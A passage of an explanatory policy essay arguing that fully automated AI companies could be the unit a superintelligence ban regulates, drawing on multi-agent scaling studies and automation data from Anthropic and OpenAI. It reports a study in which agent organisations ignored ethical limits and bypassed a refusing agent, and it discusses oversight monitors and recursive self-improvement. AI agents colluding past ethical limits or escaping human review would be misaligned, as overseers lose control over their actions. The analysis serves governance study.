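# Fully automated AI companies as the regulated unit of a superintelligence ban

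## What is a fully automated AI company, and why would a superintelligence ban look at it?

A fully automated AI company is a company where AI agents do most of the research, management and operations, even if humans still own it or sit on its board. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal with little human direction. For example, it might write and test a program, or find a supplier and pay the invoice.

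Since 2025, scientists, public figures and some legislators have asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, which roughly means AI that beats every human at nearly every mental task. A ban has to specify what it covers, and the natural choice is a single very powerful model. Very little has been written about the less obvious choice of a company full of weaker models. Legal scholars have argued for regulating AI developers as companies, and other writers have imagined firms without human staff, but the two discussions have mostly been separate.

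### Models, systems and companies

A model is the trained network, the very large set of numbers that training produces. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and computing power that run them. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction increasingly matters. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to think, though the model itself stays the same. They also describe developers who split a hard task among many agents working in parallel. They argue that regulators should not count on a system of dozens or hundreds of small models being less dangerous than one big model just because each small one took less computing power to train.

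A company is larger again. It owns or rents the systems, holds the money, keeps the trade secrets and signs the contracts.

The regulated unit is the thing to which a legal duty or prohibition attaches, and it can be a model, a system, a use or an organization. Regulating a model is like approving a single drug, while regulating a system is like inspecting a whole car for roadworthiness. Regulating a use is like setting a speed limit, which governs how people drive. Regulating an organization is like supervising a bank, which continues even as the bank's products change.

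Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation of frontier AI, meaning rules that apply to an organization because of what it is or does, whatever the properties of any one product. They compare drug manufacturing with banking. A manufacturer can usually do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe financial product risky. They think frontier AI development resembles banking, because a developer can guard its secrets badly or use its own models recklessly in-house, and inspecting a single model would reveal neither problem.

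Any such rule needs a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a model or company under it. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that instead uses actual or planned spending of more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The figure is illustrative, and they take no position on how strict the resulting duties should be. Using this trigger for a ban goes beyond what they propose.

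### What the Statement on Superintelligence covers

The call for a ban reached a wide public with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, released on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

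The paragraph of context above the Statement defines superintelligence as something many leading AI companies aim to build that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it more loosely as "artificial intelligence capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", and then refers to "such systems". The difference between "essentially all" and "most" could matter a good deal in court, because an AI that outperformed everyone at most tasks but did much worse than humans at a few would meet the press release's definition and might well not meet the first one.

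Both texts mention companies only as builders of superintelligence. Castanet's news story *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also treated them that way, describing the letter as aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta. Neither text settles whether an organization could itself be a superintelligence if none of the models inside it were.

The statement was only 30 words long and meant to gather signatures, so it would be unfair to hold this against it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But legislators have since started writing bills, including the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and a bill needs a definition that someone can apply.

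The ambiguity is older than the Statement. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open how it might be built, allowing for "an ensemble of networked computers". In the next paragraph he ruled companies out because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He was writing about organizations made of people. A company made of networked computers fits both what he included and what he excluded, and his conversation example doesn't help rule it out, since such a company could presumably answer at once.

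Some people who write about superintelligence already describe it as a group of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes it as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The legal scholar Noam Kolt defines it in terms of AI agents, in the plural, and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*). Whether many agents could add up to a superintelligence is a separate question, but if they could, a group of them with a bank account and a board of directors would look a lot like a company.

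### An automated business and an automated AI developer

Two different things go by the name of an automated company, and a ban has different reasons to care about each.

A fully automated AI company can be an ordinary business run by AI agents. Kolt describes a startup whose founder, instead of hiring a small team, uses one agent for market research, another for the product prototype and a third for revenue forecasts. After the founder's first instructions, the agents work without human oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* mentions agents that move money and run a cafe. The term can also mean an AI developer that has automated its own research, so that agents design the experiments, write the training code and produce the next model.

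An AI developer with automated research can build a better model and use it to develop the next one, whereas an accounting firm run by agents can only use the models it can buy, however good it is at accounting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

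This second kind of company is the obvious worry for a ban on *developing* superintelligence, because the forbidden act could take place inside it and outsiders might not see it coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that extreme "intelligence explosion" scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

Automated research also undermines rules that attach to models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that trains a model with enough compute to come under a threshold rule, then uses it to discover a much more efficient design. A new model built on that design needs so little compute that it stays below the threshold. The law would have to settle whether the new model is covered anyway because a covered model helped invent it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers also did much of the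 inventing or if the new model goes on to discover a third design. A legislature could answer these questions, but different legislatures would answer them differently, and the questions would come up again with each generation of models, even though the company stayed the same.

Ban advocates have also moved toward regulating what companies do with their models. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's policy director asked governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe (Brakel 2026, in *We must pressure AI companies*). This limit would apply well before any of the models counted as superintelligent.

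How urgent this is depends on whether AI can learn to choose which problems are worth working on. Anthropic concedes that its models still lag well behind people here, and a sceptic can reasonably say that this is the part of research that matters most. If so, the developer still needs human scientists. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at that, so they would speed up each round even without good judgement about direction. The argument is plausible, though it comes from a company that sells the agents, and it is a better case for faster research than for research without people.

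An ordinary automated business is mostly harmless by comparison, but it matters to a ban because it can act in the world without staff. Kolt expects agents to buy data, negotiate licences and perhaps bring lawsuits. A human firm that wanted to break a prohibition would need its employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or call a regulator. Kolt does not make this argument, but it follows from the startup he describes, where the founder is the only person who could object.

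The line between the two kinds of company is also not very firm. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed in collaboration with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a firm in which all the workers and managers are AIs. Its main claim is that people underrate the collective advantages of digital workers, above all that a firm can copy them. Such a firm can use its capital to buy computing power and run more copies of its best staff. The essay gives a stated confidence of only 25%, and it assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. If it is even partly right, an automated retailer could enter AI research by renting more computers, without recruiting any scientists.

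### Degrees of automation

Companies will not go from fully staffed to unstaffed in one step. Four degrees are enough to keep the argument straight:

1. AI assists. People do the work and get help with pieces of it. Anthropic describes its own early practice this way: staff asked chatbots for short snippets of code and pasted them into their editors.
2. AI does the work under human managers. People choose the goals and judge the results, and agents do most of what lies between. Anthropic thinks 100-person companies at this stage could eventually do the work of organizations with 10,000 or even 100,000 people.
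3. AI manages. Agents decide which projects to start, divide up the computing budget and check one another's output. Humans may sit on the board and hold a few jobs.
4. Humans only own. The shareholders are people and nobody else is. *What fully automated firms will look like* contains a warning about this arrangement: the AIs in charge would know everything about the business, and the owners outside roughly nothing.

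An AI company is fully automated, as defined above, once it reaches "AI manages". A firm of 100 people who direct a vast number of agents is highly automated, but people still run it.

The line between a fully automated AI company and other AI companies is not sharp, and current measurements do not quite locate it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports how Anthropic applies a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By Anthropic's own count, 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 in August 2026, and none had reached AL5. But the scale grades pieces of work rather than whole companies, so a developer could reach AL5 in every research project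 while a human chief executive still set the budget.

Human supervision can also become sparse long before a company announces that it has no human managers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform that August. Software checks every action before the agent takes it, and a second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. That review sends about 50 cases a week to a person.

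### An example company

Abstract rules are easier to judge against a specific case, so the company below is an invented example. AI agents manage it, and it sells services to customers and does its own AI research, which makes it both an automated business and an automated AI developer.

| Feature | Example company | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human employees | 12 | One for every 2,500 agents |
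| Human board members | 3 | |
| Agents running at once | 30,000 | About as many as on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026 |
| Yearly revenue | $700 million | Half of its research spending |
| Yearly research spending | $1.4 billion | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger: $1 billion |
| Largest training run | 8×10^24 operations | SB 1047's line: 10^26, or 12.5 times as many |

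Revenue covers at most half of the research spending, so investors must be paying for the rest. Since there are only 12 salaries to pay, most of that spending presumably goes to computing power.

The last line is the least certain, because nobody has shown that models of this size could run a business and a research programme. But small models have surprised people before. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. If the example company is possible, it falls well below the threshold of a model-based rule like SB 1047's. It exceeds the sample spending trigger by $400 million, which makes it a covered developer, provided that its research counts as the kind the trigger measures.

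## Can a company be superintelligent when none of its models is?

None of the example company's models comes close to meeting any definition of superintelligence. Whether the company as a whole could qualify depends on which kind of superintelligence the law covers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site, has a wiki entry on each.

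A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", roughly as humans are compared with other animals (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance "across many very general domains" must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*).

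Of the three forms, collective superintelligence is the one that could fit a company, because its definition sets no minimum for how intelligent each member must be. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that such a system does best at work that splits into parallel parts, and that it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually build the others. A company of mediocre agents might therefore design a model that has brilliant ideas, through long and well-organized effort, even if the company never has any itself.

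The argument that a company could be superintelligent when none of its models is then goes like this:

1. A group can be superintelligent although no member is.
2. AI agents that are not superintelligent can fill all the roles in a company.
3. Such a company can add and reorganize its members far more cheaply than a company of people can.
4. As it grows, its performance keeps rising across many kinds of work.
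5. At some size it therefore far outperforms every existing person and organization.

Under Bostrom's definition, a group can be superintelligent even if none of its members is. How far agents can already fill a company's roles can be judged from how real firms are doing. Most of the disagreement is over the claims about growth.

### What a company of copies could do

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the fullest case for cheap growth. Patel is only 25% confident in it, and he assumes much better workers than the example company has.

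Patel starts with the ability to copy AI workers. An AI firm pays once to train a worker and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give that worker several careers' worth of expertise. It can also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, so that the same judgement goes into every product plan and code review.

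The copies could then merge what they learn. A human chief executive knows the company through reports and dashboards, but Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies and absorbs their experience through written summaries, the network's internal numerical representations, or direct changes to the model's weights.

A fully automated firm could also buy more computing power to think through its most important decisions. If an AI worker costs only the computing power it uses, the expensive jobs are those that benefit from long thought. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, which might simulate years of market competition before deciding on a takeover. Human firms have no good equivalent, since hiring more advisers doesn't proportionally increase how much thought a chief executive can give a decision.

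Finally, the firm could replicate itself. Patel borrows a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that nobody can copy a corporation's people or the culture they share, an obstacle that a firm made of software doesn't face.

Patel bases his prediction of how large such a firm would get on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market is costly. The cheaper it is to coordinate inside a firm, the larger the firm grows. Copies that exchange their internal representations would coordinate very cheaply, so Patel expects firms much larger than today's. He doesn't think one firm must take over the whole economy, though, because a company's internal plans can drift away from reality. Profit and loss correct that drift, slowly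 but without bias, and a firm with no competitors would lose much of that correction.

Some of these mechanisms are more speculative than others. Developers already run many copies of a model and give models extra time to think. Merging is much further from current practice, because today's agents mostly coordinate by sending each other text. Patel himself has doubts about merging, and wonders in a footnote whether firms would want to keep a narrow channel between agents, since having to compress a thought can improve it.

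### One agent against a team

Researchers have tested a small version of the growth claim by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of agents. A fair test must give both the same total computing budget, because a team of five that uses five times as much computing may do better for that reason alone.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations in this way, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration was either a single agent or one of four kinds of team: agents who worked separately and pooled their answers, agents under a coordinator, agents who debated as equals, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some debate. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, which was 34.9% in finance, compared with 63.1% for the best team.

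| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Across all six kinds of task, the teams did 0.3% worse on average, but their results varied with how easily the work could be divided. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at operations, before the coordinator puts the findings together. Making an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team sent an agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and used its budget on messages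 about this work.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly sorted 94% of the cases on two of the benchmarks. However, the statistical term behind it weakened when they accounted for having only six benchmarks, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

They also found that coordination work grows faster than the team. The number of reasoning turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. If their formula held for the example company's 30,000 agents, which is far outside the tested range, a single task would take about 140 million turns. Companies have departments so that they don't have to run as one enormous conversation, but the useful size of a conversation does seem small. In the software projects studied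 in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the cost per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose after that.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its notation, C is everything a single agent has in front of it, M is the messages that a team derives from C, and Y is the right answer. Processing C can't add information about Y, so the messages contain at most as much information about the answer as C does, or I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). A perfect reader of C therefore never needs a team. But real models lose track of long or noisy material, so a team that filters it well can match a single agent.

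Tran and Kiela compared five team designs with a single agent on questions that require chaining several facts together. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens (word fragments) of thinking, it averaged 39.0% and a pair of debaters averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debaters won by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that was too few tokens for either side to do any useful reasoning.

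Some of the gains that seem to come from teamwork come from extra attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examines a study in which a single run averaged 67.0% and five agents in debate averaged 71.5%. Taking a vote on the five agents' first answers, with no discussion, gave 74.7%. Across nine published studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower than comparison systems that could also sample several answers or use a similar budget.

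Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also works out when discussion makes a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Average accuracy then falls whenever it starts above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so discussion helps a group that starts at 60% and hurts one that starts at 90%. The model is very simple, but it would explain why teams help least where a single agent is already good.

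A defender of the company argument can fairly reply that employees of a real firm know different things, while agents in most of these tests all read the same question. *PACE* supports this in theory, since communication can add information only when agents hold different evidence. But different evidence isn't enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split a puzzle's clues among debating agents, the agents scored below random guessing.

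### Copies make the same mistakes

If the errors of every pair of forecasters correlate at ρ, the average of any number of their forecasts is at most as accurate as the average of 1/ρ independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By that formula, the limit is about 1.3 independent forecasters for such models and between 3 and 10 for humans.

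Those three models come from different companies, and models built from the same base model are hardly more diverse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on two AI judges that shared a base model but had different random seeds. The second judge added only 0.11 to the effective size of the panel, while an independent judge would have added about 1.

Majority voting also doesn't work well when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15. Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their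 makers and designs differ.

An automated company could try to use models that make different errors, but choosing them from different model families is a poor way to do this, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). In that study, a checker from another family shared just as many errors with the original judge as a checker from the same family. Replacing the judge's verdicts helped most (10 points) where the checker's errors were least like the judge's, and least (3 points) where they were most alike. This pattern comes from only six set-ups, so it is suggestive at best.

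Copies are still useful, because a model also makes random mistakes, and a vote among copies removes many of them. But a vote can't remove a misconception that all the copies share, so the single coherent judgement that Patel hopes to get from thousands of copies of one executive would still have that executive's blind spots.

### What the experiments leave open

These results count against the idea that performance simply rises with the number of agents. They weaken the company argument less than they seem to, because most of them are about how an engineer should spend a fixed budget. A regulator has no reason to care whether a company reached a dangerous level of ability efficiently. If the example company grew from 300 agents to 30,000, it would presumably use about a hundred times the computing power, and a comparison at equal budgets leaves out that increase.

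Most agents in a company also work on separate jobs. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of an accounting firm that can do more audits than one accountant. Agents doing this kind of work rarely need to communicate, so a company can do more of it by adding agents, and few people would dispute that it could do a superhuman amount.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, using models from 2025. They leave open whether much larger groups would specialize on their own or be overwhelmed by the messages they exchange, and they note that agents that share internal representations directly might scale differently. So merging is the most important of Patel's mechanisms and also the least tested.

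There is better evidence that a company of agents can behave differently from the agents in it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organizations of agents built on the same model on 12 business tasks. One task asked for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. On average, the organizations did better on the business goals but followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely. About 78% of the gap in conduct remained after the researchers excluded every case in which an agent had refused the task. Sub-agents concentrated on their own part of a problem and overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. The paper concludes that such systems need safety tests separate from those of the models. Its results give reason to doubt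 that a regulator who has examined every model knows what the company will do, though they aren't evidence of superintelligence.

As far as anyone can tell, a company could therefore be superintelligent even if none of its models is, but no experiment has come close to showing this. The evidence does support a company with enormous capacity for work that can be easily divided, but no special depth of insight. This complicates a ban because the same description fits a large corporation.

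### The Toyota objection

Toyota can design a car, build it and sell it in most countries, which no person can do alone. A law that treats an organization as superintelligent when it outperforms any individual therefore appears to ban Toyota.

The idea behind this objection is old. Computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets out the full argument in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* Corporations reason about the world in general, beat individuals at a range of mental tasks and pursue profit, which differs from what humanity wants. On this view, they are misaligned superintelligences that society has lived with for centuries.

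Miles thinks a company resembles a superintelligence only in part. Its specialists can give it a wider range of skills than any person has, but they don't make it more skilled in any one field than the best specialist. A company that needs to win a strategy game, for example, can only hire the best player. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly argues that Microsoft could not have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, however many employees it assigned to the task. Garry Kasparov once beat the rest of the world at chess, even though his opponents cooperated over the internet. But Arbital grants that Boeing designs far better aircraft than any single engineer could, because aircraft design can be divided into parts.

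For creative work, Miles offers a toy model in which the quality of each person's ideas varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the team always uses its best idea. He reports that the best idea averages about 125 with a hundred people and 135 with a thousand. The correct figures are higher, about 150 and 165, but they show the same diminishing gains from adding people. With the example company's 30,000 agents, the average would be only about 182, even if their ideas were fully independent, which copies' ideas are not. A team also has to recognize its best idea. When the program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, and a committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

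Because of these limits, Toyota isn't superintelligent under a strict definition. It doesn't meet the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, since it can't write a better novel or prove a harder theorem than the best person it could hire. It doesn't meet Bostrom's definition either, since a collective superintelligence must outperform every current cognitive system, and Toyota is one of those.

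Bostrom's comparison would cause problems in a statute, however. One complaint in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* is that his standard rises as organizations improve. A prohibited company could become lawful just because its competitors caught up. A legislature could avoid this by using only the organizations that existed when the law passed as the comparison, but a court would still have to decide what "vastly" means.

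The objection therefore holds against a loose definition but not a strict one. Miles's reassuring analysis also omits the hard case, corporations that use AI, which he sets aside for simplicity.

### What separates the example company from Toyota

One possible reply is that a company of AI agents would react faster than an ordinary corporation. A corporation gets a lot of work done but takes a long time to react. Miles points out that no system can react faster than its slowest component, which in a corporation is a person. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control corporations at all. A company of agents would not have this limit, which is an excellent reason to worry about it. But speed is a poor way to define such a company, because trading software and automated call centres also react quickly. A court would also have to choose which task to time, and a company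 could add delays to pass the test.

Another real difference is that Toyota can't copy its engineers the way an AI company can copy its agents. But Toyota can also rent AI agents and run thousands of copies of them. A limit on the number of agents would also measure the wrong thing, because in the experiments that number predicted performance poorly. Performance depended on whether the work could be divided among the agents.

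Breadth of advantage is closest to what a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent. A company that far outperformed every existing organization in science, strategy, persuasion and engineering should be called superintelligent, whatever it consisted of. But this would be hard to prove, because no accepted test exists for a whole company and the result would depend on which tasks the regulator picked. Teams of agents did anywhere from 70% worse to 81% better than a single agent, depending on the task. The proof would also come only once the company was already that capable, which is too late for a ban on development.

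The remaining condition is that the company has no human members. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies consist of people who would balk at some things, and that executives hold back from fear of personal punishment. In the AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues built, an agent that refused to take part made little difference because the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Human colleagues can ignore an objector too, but that person still has a conscience, can contact outsiders and can be held legally responsible. Courts and regulators already know how to establish who works for a company and who made a decision. Toyota clearly has human members, so it would never need an exemption.

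Of the four, this is the only line that a regulator could apply before the harm is done, but it doesn't measure intelligence. It would cover a harmless vending business run by agents, so it needs a second condition about scale or AI research. It would also miss the example company if the law only counted staff, because 12 people work there. Regulators would have to examine what those 12 people decide. The law would prohibit the company for what it might become or build, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that it is already superintelligent.

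## How close are real companies to running without people?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents now do much of the research work, while people still choose the projects and judge the results. Both companies are therefore at the second of the four degrees of automation, where AI does the work under human managers. It is harder to say how far they are from the third, where AI manages, because nearly all the data comes from the developers. Ordinary businesses have provided less evidence, and some of the most vivid evidence comes from an office vending machine.

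### What Anthropic means by "leads"

The 26% figure for the most automated part of Anthropic's research comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index by examining internal records of its work, including Slack messages. Anthropic rated research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5 and calculated the share at each level.

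Anthropic calls AL4 "leads", and the share of work at that level had been under 1% in February. Claude, Anthropic's model, is less independent at AL4 than the name suggests, because a person still sets the task and supervises. The AI would also identify the problem, decide what work it required, and then develop, test and deploy a solution only at AL5.

Raj also reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Since 26% was at AL4 and none was at AL5, at least 64% was at AL3, so people still closely directed most of the work at Anthropic in August.

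The index could exaggerate how fast automation is increasing. Suppose a researcher used to check an agent's work every 20 minutes and now checks it at the end of the day. The task moves from AL3 to AL4, although the agent may be only slightly more reliable than before. If many researchers started checking less often at about the same time, the share of work at AL4 would jump. The index also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and a decision as important as which experiment gets the most computing power might take only one meeting.

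Anthropic also used its own models for the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across the industry. If Anthropic switched to a newer rating model, the score could change even if the work stayed the same. If a law used such an index as its trigger, the company would also have a reason to keep its score low.

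### An intern that still needs help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces a different kind of milestone, an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count the same as eight hours spent solving the problem.

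If the example company's 30,000 agents run around the clock, they put in 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day, or 7,500 for each of its 12 people. That is about 2,400 times OpenAI's ratio. But the gap could narrow quickly, because OpenAI's ratio more than tripled in under three months, and any company can raise its ratio by employing fewer people.

OpenAI's data on interventions is more informative about independence. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. This excludes failed tasks, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished correctly and alone must be lower still. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering as the work became more complex. This need for steering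 is a significant limitation for a system whose definition includes tasks lasting several days.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. Word counts probably understate the importance of planning, because cancelling a project takes very few words. But OpenAI says directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

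### Does faster work mean faster progress?

A developer could use a vast number of agents without making better models any sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking into this. Its researchers examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own index of benchmark results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gives a wider range for the true speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls this number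 very uncertain.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, putting their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

But the employees and METR could both be roughly right. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the total speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

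1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents make 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the formula gives a total speed-up of about 2. Even infinitely fast agents would only raise it to 2.2, because the remaining 45% would still take just as long. The 55% is invented, but Anthropic has run into the same effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

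This gives developers a reason, largely unrelated to salaries, to remove people. Once agents do the easier half of the work very quickly, even much better agents add little unless they also take over the other half. A developer in a race would then be under pressure to automate reviewing and deciding, the jobs that keep it at the second degree.

Some people expect the acceleration to be self-reinforcing, since better models speed up the research that produces better models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

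The loop can sustain itself only if each generation of models speeds up research more than the next generation's harder problems slow it down. A single doubling of the pace of research isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because handing routine work to agents might double the pace once and then leave it there, while a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. It also warns that the benchmark index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. But the estimate could be too low if agents take over more of the research.

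### Research projects without a researcher

METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Testing how AI works without human direction requires giving an agent a whole project.

Many tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can mark. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But in these tasks, other researchers had already chosen the question and worked out how to answer it.

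In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result as conference reviewers would. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for computing hardware, and full web access. They could delegate work to other agents and send their drafts to AI reviewers.

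| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| When the agent settled on an approach | After 5 hours, having planned 42 | 40 hours earlier than planned |
| Share of the model budget it used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, compared with the original paper | 16 to 52 | 36 to 69 |

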